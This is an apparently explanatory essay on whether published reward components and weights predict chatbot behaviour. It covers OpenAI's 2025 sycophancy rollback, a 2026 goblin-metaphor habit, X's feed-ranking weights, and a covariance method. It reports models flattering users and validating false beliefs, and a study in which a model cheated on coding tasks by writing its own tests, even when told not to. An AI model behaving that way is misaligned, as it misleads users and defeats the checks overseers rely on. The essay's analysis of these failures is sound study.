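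These were small models answering single requests, and the tests measured general quality, not flattery. The exact figures won't carry over to a commercial chatbot, whose developer may draw prompts from far more sources. Even the direction of a side effect can differ between studies. In Yin's experiment, training on mathematics with an answer checker raised a coding test score from 58.5% to 82.9%. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made models worse at coding.

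Knowing the share of each kind of prompt would still not show how much each kind influences the model. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained models on several tasks at once and drew prompts from each task equally often. They measured each task's gradient, which is the change it contributes to the model's parameters at each step. In one mix, basic arithmetic produced squared gradients up to 33 times larger than those of harder mathematics problems. This is roughly like training on arithmetic with a learning rate 5.7 times higher.

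Arithmetic produced larger gradients but improved least in the second half of training, so the larger gradients did not mean that the model had more to learn from it. Differences in reward or response length did not explain them either. The normalization in GRPO, the optimizer used, did not even out the tasks' influence. A developer could truthfully report equal weights and equal numbers of prompts for arithmetic and harder mathematics, and arithmetic would still dominate the updates.

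## Two deployed cases at OpenAI: sycophancy in 2025 and creature metaphors in 2026

Most of the experiments described so far used small models, and some used simulated users. OpenAI has published accounts of two occasions when reward signals changed ChatGPT itself in ways the company hadn't intended. In April 2025, when OpenAI counted 500 million weekly users, an update made the chatbot flatter people. The following winter, newer versions developed a habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI investigated both cases with full access to its training data, while outsiders have mostly had to rely on what the company and its employees chose to tell them.

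### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential, according to a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

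Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI explained the failure on May 2. The update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to sycophancy in combination with the others. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't say what the primary signal measures.

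Adding a reward component can weaken an existing one even if the developer keeps the old weight. In a plain weighted sum, the old component contributes as much as before, and the new one can only outweigh it. But if the optimizer divides the total by its standard deviation, the old component's contribution shrinks. Suppose the primary signal's weighted scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 across the responses to a prompt, and those of a new, uncorrelated signal have a standard deviation of 0.4. The total then has a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 instead of 0.3 leaves the primary signal with 60% of its former influence, although its published weight is the same. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether either effect occurred in April.

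Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation, that OpenAI's teams examined what went into the update and found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a similar admission from Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback.

Attributing a behavior to one signal and attributing it to a combination of signals can both be correct. In the earlier example with a tone signal and a conversation signal, removing either one cuts agreement with false beliefs from 47.6% to less than 14%, so an engineer who tried removing only one would conclude that the removed signal was the cause. To separate the effects of three changes, OpenAI would have to train a model with each of the eight possible combinations and compare how often the models flatter users.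 The company hasn't published that comparison or a simpler one that removes one change at a time.

### What OpenAI's tests found before the launch

The update generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. In A/B tests, a small share of users got the new model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each candidate model, said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

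Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose this model from many versions of GPT-4o that engineers had made with slightly different recipes. The company narrowed them down to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in the A/B tests preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user.

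The two accounts differ on how specific this objection was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy, apparently before the launch decision.

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec already discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

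The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares this kind of launch decision to a step of reinforcement learning. In both, the developer keeps a change if it improves the objective and otherwise discards it. Choosing once among a handful of candidates influences the model much less than thousands of training updates do, but a company that chooses this way for every release repeatedly pushes its models in the same direction.

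Lambert (2025), who writes about post-training, doubts in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that anyone at OpenAI wanted a flattering chatbot. He had talked to leading people who train model behavior at several companies and reports that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". This doesn't conflict with what the employees told the Times, because they were describing how a model was chosen for launch.

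### What a list would have shown in April 2025

If OpenAI had published its reward components and weights for both the March and April versions of GPT-4o, the lists would not have included memory or fresher data, two of the three changes it later named. Only the third, the use of user feedback, clearly involved a reward component. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory broadly increases it. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, memory allowed a chatbot to treat gullible users differently.

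OpenAI's other examples of what its reward signals measure include whether answers are correct and whether they follow the Model Spec, which might have been reassuring.

Even so, the name of the new component would have worried some experts. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, responded to the company's explanation by writing that "including thumbs up data at all is risky", since people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong. Lambert quotes John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the response, as happens with ChatGPT's thumbs-up data. Lambert also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up, since frustration gives people a more obvious reason to click thumbs-down.

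This is a good argument for publishing the list. Lowe and Schulman did not need weights or scores to see the danger. If the new entry had said where the ratings came from, an outsider could have asked OpenAI before the launch whether it had tested the model for sycophancy. An honest answer would have been that no launch test covered it, and the embarrassment might have delayed the release.

The warning couldn't have supported a forecast, though, because it would have been much the same whether the thumbs-up component had a large effect or a negligible one. It would also have applied to many other chatbots. Fortune (2025) reported that experts considered sycophancy a concern across the industry, and that fully addressing it would probably require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

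The March version of GPT-4o is a difficult case for predicting flattery from a newly added reward component. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) quotes OpenAI CEO Sam Altman saying on April 27 that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the March version, which OpenAI had just decided to restore. If OpenAI first added the thumbs-up reward in April, a list of the March version's reward components would not have included it, even though that version also flattered users.

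The data may not have been new, either. In its first explanation, on April 29, OpenAI said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models, but didn't say how. Three days later it described an "additional reward signal" based on this feedback. The company may have used the feedback as a reward signal for the first time, or added a second such signal to an existing one. An outsider comparing lists of reward components from before and after the update would have needed to know which.

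Outsiders could compare the exact system prompts from before and after the Sunday-night fix, but the comparison misled them. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the old prompt, which had leaked, told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid flattery. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had said that the original system message had unintended effects, so Willison reasonably presented the old prompt as the cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" phrase was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. A suspicious new line in a list of rewards could mislead readers in the same way.

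### Goblins

The second case was an odd verbal habit, the use of creature metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the habit to the training for Nerdy, one of the personalities users can choose for ChatGPT.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

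OpenAI saw a bigger increase with GPT-5.4 and investigated again. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in all others. The parts of the Nerdy system prompt that OpenAI published include instructions to use playful language but no mention of creatures.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to search the responses generated during reinforcement learning. Codex compared the rewards of responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of responses to the same task that contained neither. This comparison measures a reward gap, the average reward of responses that show a behavior minus the average reward of those that don't. The reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for responses with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

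OpenAI didn't publish the size of the gap or the weight on the Nerdy reward. The comparison also doesn't show that the scorer rewarded the goblins themselves. A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the scorer may have been rewarding that playfulness. Either way, training makes the whole response more likely, including the mention of a goblin.

Goblins also appeared in responses to people who had never chosen Nerdy, which was harder to explain because OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only to responses generated with the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI found that during training, goblin and gremlin mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion without that prompt as with it. For a rare behavior, the exponential formula would predict this if the reward had applied everywhere. If training multiplies the odds by ten, for example, mentions might rise from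 0.1% to 1% of Nerdy responses and from 0.001% to 0.01% of others, becoming more common in both but remaining concentrated in Nerdy responses.

The habit also spread through fine-tuning. Some of the playful responses that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, and when OpenAI used such responses for fine-tuning, the model became more likely to mention them. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but concluded that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

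OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal that favored mentions of goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause of these mentions. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even with Nerdy responses excluded. When employees noticed the mentions in Codex, the company added an instruction to suppress them, and it later published a command that let users restore them.

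OpenAI's explanation is plausible but partly an inference. The company wrote that the evidence taken together "suggests" that the habit spread from the Nerdy training. It didn't publish results from a training run that left out the Nerdy reward and kept everything else the same.

### When a habit stays with one personality

Independent researchers have since tested how such a habit spreads in small models. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned models of 4 and 8 billion parameters to mention goblins under various system prompts, one of which was the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt. In one experiment they trained the models in two stages, first without a system prompt and then with one. The table shows how often the models mentioned goblins, averaged over three choices of the second-stage prompt.

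| Training | Mentions under the second-stage prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Models trained only on the second stage learned a habit that almost never appeared under other prompts. When the first stage came before it, the same training raised mentions under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. Earlier training can therefore affect whether a habit stays with one personality.

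The earlier training can be on a different behavior. When Zhao and colleagues trained on goblins first and then trained sycophancy under a particular prompt, the difference between sycophancy under that prompt and elsewhere shrank from 20.7 percentage points to 7.4. The size of this effect varied between pairs of behaviors.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona that influences its behavior under every prompt, so the effects of training that changes this persona spread widely. To test this, they measured how much a model's internal activity under each training prompt differed from its activity with no system prompt. Larger differences correlated with narrower habits, at an average of 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.59 for the larger one. Outsiders can't make this measurement for ChatGPT because they don't have access to its internal activity.

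The goblin experiments used fine-tuning on examples, whereas OpenAI's goblins began with a reward. But Zhao and colleagues also ran a reinforcement learning experiment in which a model could cheat on coding problems by defining its own test. After training under a prompt that described it as an expert programmer, the model cheated in 42% to 55% of its responses under four prompts, including 53.6% under one that told it not to. When they added a penalty for changing how the model responds with no system prompt, cheating fell to 0.2% or less under all four, and the model kept most of its gains in accuracy. Both training runs used the same rewards of 3.0 for passing and 0.5 for code that compiles.

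### What a list would have shown about the goblins

A published list of reward components for GPT-5.4 might have included an entry such as "Nerdy personality", with a weight and a note that it applied only to responses with the Nerdy prompt. A reader could have correctly predicted more playful language for people who chose Nerdy, but nothing in the entry would have suggested goblin metaphors. The scope note would have made predictions about other users worse, because a reader would have expected no effect on the other 97.5% of responses.

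It's also hard to imagine anyone issuing a warning like Lowe's about a reward for playfulness. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention that a researcher had identified the risk of sycophantic models by 2021, so an expert who saw "thumbs-up data" in 2025 knew what to look for. No comparable research would have led anyone to count mentions of goblins when testing the playfulness reward.

The list of reward components could have been even less informative for GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't say whether that model's own reinforcement learning included the Nerdy reward. Even if the company had removed it in time, the creature words would have remained in the fine-tuning data, which the list doesn't cover. An outsider who saw the Nerdy entry disappear between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 might have predicted fewer mentions of goblins, but they increased.

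The goblin metaphors did little harm, and OpenAI acknowledges that some people found them delightful. The case also shows how much easier it is to explain a behavior than to foresee it. Once OpenAI's staff had a word to search for, they could use the responses and their scores to identify the reward responsible. They knew to search for "goblin" because a safety researcher had come across the word a few times while using the model.

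## What outsiders learned when companies published formulas and training recipes

On March 31, 2023, Twitter released much of the code that chooses posts for its For You feed, along with the weighted formula that ranks them. The company, which renamed itself X that July, has released code for the feed several more times, sometimes with the weights and sometimes without. Over the same years, researchers measured what the feed showed people, so we can compare their findings with what an outsider could have learned from the formula alone.

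### Twitter's ranking formula

When a user opened Twitter's feed, trained models predicted how likely that user was to like, retweet or reply to each candidate post, among other actions. Twitter multiplied each probability by a weight and added the products, and posts with higher totals appeared higher. The sum has the same form as a chatbot's total reward, with predicted probabilities in place of component scores.

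*What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) reported the weights from a file that accompanied the code. Compared with a retweet, a like counted half as much, a reply counted 27 times as much, and a reply that the post's author responded to counted 75 times as much. Twitter soon replaced the file. *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* (Landian News) listed the new weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, so the weight on replies had halved.

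Suppose the models predict a 20% chance that a user will like a friend's dog photo, a 1% chance of a retweet and a 1% chance of a reply. With the new weights, the photo scores 0.100 + 0.010 + 0.135 = 0.245. For an insulting political post, the models predict a 2% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a retweet and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.010 + 0.010 + 0.405 = 0.425 and ranks above the photo. If the predicted chance of a reply to the insult were 1%, it would score 0.155 and rank below the photo. So the ranking depends on the models' predictions as much as on the weights, and outsiders couldn't run the models. Twitter said it was withholding the training data and the models' parameters to protect users' safety and privacy.

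Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, assessed the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute and called publishing the formula "a big deal". No major social media platform had done it before. Readers could see which actions Twitter counted as engagement, and that a predicted click on "not interested" had a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by clicking it. Narayanan also pointed out that the formula wasn't in the code, because engineers adjust the weights often and store them separately. Twitter could have published the formula without any code, and the code would have been much less informative without the formula.

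But Narayanan thought the formula was far from enough to understand the feed's overall behavior. Without the models, no one outside Twitter could work out why a given user saw a given tweet, or why the feed amplified some kinds of content. The code showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of tweets from paying subscribers by 4 for users who followed them and by 2 for users who didn't. Narayanan warned that this didn't mean the tweets got two to four times the reach. Suppose a subscriber's tweet scores 0.3 and Twitter doubles it to 0.6. In a feed where every other candidate scores between 0.4 and 0.5, the tweet moves from last place to first. In a feed where the others all score above 0.7, or all below 0.2, its position doesn't change. A tweet's position also affects how many people respond to it, and their responses affect later predictions. Only Twitter could have measured the total effect,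 by turning the boost off for some users.

Even the names of the signals were ambiguous. Narayanan thought it a good sign that the formula didn't appear to use passive behavior, such as pausing on a tweet while scrolling. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) lists "lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes" among the ten predicted behaviors. Both descriptions can be right if the two minutes begin only after a user opens the tweet.

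Some readers of the code made outright mistakes. Early reports claimed Twitter was suppressing tweets about Ukraine, but Messing found that the relevant code belonged to Spaces, the company's live audio product. Others announced they had found the ranking parameters when they were looking at settings for a search tool.

### Measuring the feed without the formula

Milli and colleagues collected their data in February 2023, a month before Twitter published anything. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their personalized feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

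The personalized tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers felt worse about those opponents after seeing them, and they didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose for them. Someone with the formula could have guessed some of this from the weight on replies, but that weight is equally compatible with a feed full of friendly conversation.

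Milli and colleagues were specialists who knew what kind of objective Twitter was optimizing, but one of the predictions they had registered in advance failed. They expected people to feel happier, and less angry, sad or anxious, when reading the personalized tweets, because platforms test how well their algorithms retain users. People did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

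Twitter itself had even better evidence. For years it kept nearly 2 million daily active accounts on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) compared them with other users and found that the personalized feed amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. The experiment didn't require interpreting the ranking formula, but only Twitter could run it.

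Outsiders can also build a substitute for the missing models. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, used a browser extension to record volunteers' 16.7 million tweet views, 91,129 likes and 20,724 retweets. They trained models on these records to predict likes and retweets, then simulated the feeds of 6,363 French accounts. Across all users, the simulated ranking could give the same impression as Twitter's experiment, that the algorithm favored the right. When they grouped users by their politics, the ranking mostly favored content each group already agreed with.

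Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cited Twitter's published design but didn't use its weights. They gave equal weight to the probabilities of a like and a retweet, and left out replies, which Twitter weighted far more heavily. Their simulation used the general form of Twitter's formula, and everything else came from their own data. It also treated each session separately, so users' reactions couldn't change what the simulated algorithm showed them next.

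Northwestern University (2026) describes a study in which researchers ran their own ranking algorithms on real people's feeds. One was built to resemble the engagement-based ranking of X and Meta, and another gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. Over two months and roughly 20 million posts, the second algorithm reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. The researchers could change a ranking rule and observe the result, which no one can do with a published list alone.

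### Code without weights

When Twitter first released its code, Elon Musk, the company's owner, promised that any interested person could "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". In *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), Bekavac and Mayer tested how far the version released in September 2025, about 615,000 lines of code, met that standard. They started from the code that assembles a user's feed and traced each decision back to whatever produced it, noting every point where the trail left the public code.

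They found 13 such dead ends, including the production values of the 30 ranking weights. The public code set all 30 to 0.0 by default, so running the formula as released would have given every post a score of zero. The code did limit each weight's range. The weight on reports, for example, had to be between −20,000 and 0, so a predicted report could never help a post. But 22 of the 30 weights could range from −10,000 to 10,000, so for most signals an outsider couldn't tell from the limits whether X rewarded or penalized the action.

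Between X's 2023 and 2025 releases, the boost for paying subscribers also disappeared from the part of the code that ran. But Bekavac and Mayer found that the ranking model still received each author's subscription status as an input. The model could have learned to raise subscribers' scores, lower them or ignore their status, and nothing in the release showed which, so the missing boost didn't prove that X had stopped favoring subscribers. A chatbot developer could similarly delete "user approval" from its list of reward components while training its "helpfulness" reward model on the same users' ratings.

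X had also begun to use Grok, its own language model, to label posts as spam, "slop" or low quality. The release included the labels' names but not their definitions. Bekavac and Mayer argue that a name guarantees little about what it covers. Their example is Meta's AI agent Muse, whose "safety blocklist" included the websites of The New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

The public code could mislead even careful readers, because X had left old code in place. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to undefined parameters in files that the 2025 feed no longer used, including the 17 engagement weights of the 2023 ranker. They would have reported these as gaps in the current system if they hadn't checked whether anything still called the files.

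On January 20, 2026, X published rewritten code for its feed in a new repository. PPC Land (2026) reports that Musk had promised to repeat the release every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. X again left out the weights, citing "security reasons". In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code "redacted" and said it gave only a pretense of transparency because no one could use it for an audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms at the University of Graz, said researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data may stay biased regardless of the rest of the system.

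Within days, X users were explaining in popular posts how to go viral under the new algorithm, with advice to post videos or stick to one subject. Thickstun said that no one could draw such conclusions from what X had released.

The security argument has some merit, because people who know the weights can design posts to exploit them, and full details of a spam filter would help spammers. Narayanan acknowledged this risk in 2023 but thought platforms could detect such gaming and make their algorithms more resistant to it. X soon reversed its position anyway.

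### The weights of August 2026

X published another major update on May 15, according to *X For You Feed Algorithm* (nisalrenuja, 2026). In July, Musk announced that X would release its entire codebase after a security review and invite third parties to check that the running system matched it (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). On August 13, X added the working weights and much of its filtering code (Antipov, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, 2026, in Russian).

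Social Media Today lists the main weights, which a Business Insider reporter extracted from the code. The table compares three of them with the 2023 weights.

| Predicted action | March 2023 | Revised 2023 file | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retweet or repost | 1 | 1 | about 1 |
| Reply | 27 | 13.5 | about 5 |

Copying a post's link had the highest positive weight on this list, about 20. A report had a weight of −234, a mute −59 and a block −31.

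*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI, explains that each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take an action. The formula doesn't count past likes or reports. Many readers instead took the weights as points for each action, and a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Rare actions need large weights to have any influence because their predicted chances are usually so small. If a viewer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting a post, the report weight of −234 lowers the post's score by 0.023, which a 4.7% chance of a like would offset.

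The new list allowed some useful comparisons. In 2023, Narayanan had welcomed the apparent absence of a signal for pausing on a post. By August 2026 the formula included one, with a weight of 0.004 for each second of predicted viewing time. If the prediction is in ordinary seconds, 30 of them add 0.12 to the score, as much as a 24% chance of a like. Anyone worried about passive attention could now ask X why it had added this signal and what effect it had.

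The drop in the weight on replies is harder to interpret because the 2026 system uses a different model, which predicts about sixty things instead of ten. If it predicts more replies than the old model, replies could influence the feed as much as before.

A study that appeared the same week suggested why replies mattered. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes how Ziv Epstein and colleagues collected the X feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024 and compared the posts with each user's stated values. The algorithm tended to amplify posts that conflicted with those values. People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, but often replied to posts they objected to. Replies were only 6.8% of their interactions, yet seemed to have an outsized effect on what they saw next. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm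 Disagrees With You* (2026) summarizes the problem as an algorithm that wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest.

The 2023 weights help explain how replies could matter so much despite being a small share of interactions. If all the other interactions had been likes, and the revised weights of 13.5 for replies and 0.5 for likes had still applied in 2024, replies would have made up about two-thirds of the weighted total. This calculation is rough, since X's 2024 weights aren't public and some of the other interactions were reposts. But a formula that weights replies heavily and a survey showing that people reply in anger are much more informative together than separately. Epstein's study was observational, so it couldn't establish the cause by itself.

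Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the algorithm no longer favored replies in this way, but confirmed that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts that provoke people into responding. In July, X had given the reply prediction "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

Because X had published the weights, outsiders could check part of this statement. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is an original one. That makes the weight 20, which is four times the usual value, not fifteen times. Bier may have misspoken, or X may have changed the number between July and August. Most users would care more about the other half of the statement, that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude.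 Checking that would take measurements of people's feeds from before and after the change, which the code doesn't contain.

It is also unclear how much of the August system outsiders can run. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, as saying that people could run the ranker outside the company. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the release, says that X published the design of its ranking model, Phoenix, but not the parameters of the version in use. It says X also left out Grok-related prompts and several filtering thresholds. If the guide is right, outsiders can run the ranker's code but can't reproduce the predictions that X multiplies by its weights.

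### From ranked feeds to trained chatbots

X and chatbot developers both use weights to add up scores, but at different times. X applies its weights whenever it scores posts for a feed, so a published list can describe how the feed works today, and raising a weight from 5 to 20 can change what people see within minutes. A chatbot's developer uses reward weights during training, not when the chatbot answers a question. Their effect survives only in the model's parameters, so a published list describes part of the chatbot's history. For example, goblin metaphors became more common in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 even though the company had retired the personality whose reward encouraged them.

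If X doubled all its weights, every score in the basic formula would double and the order of the posts would stay the same. But doubling all of a chatbot's reward weights would change its behavior, because it is equivalent to doubling β.

A chatbot's behavior is harder to predict from disclosed weights than a feed's ranking is. With X's models and a user's history, someone could calculate a particular post's score exactly. Having every scorer used to train a chatbot would not allow a similar calculation of its response, because the response also depends on the base policy and on everything that happened during training.

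Checking a chatbot's behavior is easier than checking a feed's. Milli and colleagues needed 806 volunteers because every user's feed is different and private. Anyone can send a chatbot the same question about a food truck a thousand times and count the flattering answers, although memory and other personal settings may change the answers a particular user gets.

Some chatbot developers also publish far more than X has. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute, released Tülu 3 in 2024 with its post-training data, its code and the parameters of the trained models. In the last stage of post-training, the model earned a reward when a program verified that it had solved a mathematics problem or followed a precise instruction. An outsider would learn almost nothing about tone or flattery from a list of that stage's reward components. They would have to look at the published example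 responses and comparisons between responses used in earlier stages.

With a recipe this complete, outsiders can repeat the training, change one ingredient and compare the results instead of reasoning from the weights. OpenAI's own engineers can do the same with ChatGPT. Several of the experiments described earlier depended on open models from the same institute. Those experiments also showed that one repetition isn't enough, since the two Olmo models that Golechha and colleagues trained with different random seeds behaved quite differently. An outsider who reran a recipe only once might wrongly accuse an honest developer.

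A company that trains on its users' conversations would find it harder to publish a recipe like Tülu 3's. Twitter withheld its training data partly because the data recorded what real people had read and liked. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings as a reward, which worried outside experts more than any other part of the update. Those ratings came from private conversations, so releasing them would raise the same privacy problem.

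## Measurements that predict which way a behavior will move

Repeating a developer's training is expensive, and no one outside OpenAI can do it for ChatGPT. A cheaper measurement can often predict whether training will make a behavior more or less common. It requires a sample of the base policy's responses, their rewards, and a way to tell which responses show the behavior. Shapira and colleagues proved when the prediction holds and tested it on sycophancy.

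### The covariance theorem

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. To calculate it for a set of responses, one takes each response's difference from the average on both quantities, multiplies the two differences and averages the products. The result is positive if responses that are above average on one quantity tend to be above average on the other, and negative if they tend to be below.

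Take the user who believes that people use only a tenth of their brains. We score each response 1 if it agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it, so the average score is the rate of agreement. According to the theorem, ideal training changes this rate by

covariance of agreement with exp(β × reward) / Z,

where the covariance is calculated over the base policy's responses to the prompt. The proof is short. Under the exponential formula, training multiplies each response's probability by exp(β × reward) / Z. The new rate is therefore the base policy's average of agreement × exp(β × reward), divided by Z. Z is itself the average of exp(β × reward), so subtracting the old rate leaves the covariance divided by Z. And since Z is always positive, the covariance alone determines whether agreement rises or falls.

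When β is small, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the change is approximately

β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap,

where p is the base policy's rate of agreement and the reward gap is positive if agreeing responses earn more on average than correcting ones. None of the other factors can be negative, so the direction depends only on the sign of the gap.

The approximation gets the direction of the change right in all three examples below, but it gets the size right only under weak training. With p at 30% and a gap of 0.2, it predicts 34.2% agreement at β = 1, where the exact figure is 34.4%. At β = 5 it predicts 51.0% instead of 53.8%, and at β = 20 it predicts an impossible 114%.

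Shapira and colleagues also prove that, as β increases, agreement always changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the current policy. A developer can therefore measure the gap again partway through training. If it has turned negative, a little more training should reduce agreement, even if the first measurement predicted an increase.

The average gap over many prompts can give the wrong direction. Suppose agreeing earns 1 point more than correcting on one prompt, but the base policy agrees only 1% of the time. On a second prompt, agreeing earns 0.2 points less and the base policy agrees half the time. The average gap is +0.4, yet weak training lowers agreement overall, because the effect of each gap is weighted by p × (1 − p), where p is the base policy's probability of agreeing. This weight is only about 0.01 for the first prompt and 0.25 for the second.

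### Adding up the gaps

Covariance is additive, so the total reward gap is the sum of each component's gap multiplied by its weight. The weights are almost useless alone but become informative once the developer also publishes the gaps. The table combines the two for the version of the example in which the approval scorer gives 5 for agreeing.

| Component | Agreeing minus correcting | Reward weight | Contribution |
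|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Approval | +5 | 0.2 | +1.0 |
| Total | | | +0.2 |

An outsider who knew only the weights would predict that training reduces false agreements. Knowing the gaps as well, the outsider can correctly predict an increase and calculate that the approval weight would have to fall below 0.16 before training reduced agreement.

This works only if the developer reports each gap on the scale the training code uses when it applies the weight. If the code divides approval scores by 5 before weighting them but the developer publishes the raw gap of +5, an outsider will calculate a total of +0.2 when the true total is −0.6. With an optimizer such as GDPO, which rescales each component separately, the developer has to measure the gaps after rescaling.

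Gaps add up even when their effects on the chatbot don't. In the earlier example, the models trained with only the tone signal or only the conversation signal passed the company's test, but together the two signals moved the gap from −0.60 to +0.15. Adding up the gaps would have shown that a release with both signals would agree with false beliefs more often than the base policy did.

A gap in a learned component such as "user approval" comes from raters' choices between agreeing and correcting responses. If the Bradley–Terry model fits those choices perfectly, the gap equals the average log-odds of raters picking the agreeing response. The gap can therefore be negative even when agreeing responses win most comparisons. Suppose raters pick a typical agreeing response over a correction 55% of the time, but one agreeing response in twenty is so bad that they pick it only 1% of the time. Agreeing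 responses then win 52% of the comparisons, but the gap is −0.04. If the Bradley–Terry model fits badly, even the average log-odds can have the wrong sign.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that gaps in favor of agreement are larger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, since that person may share the mistaken belief. John Schulman suspected the same of ChatGPT's thumbs-up data.

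### Tests on public reward models

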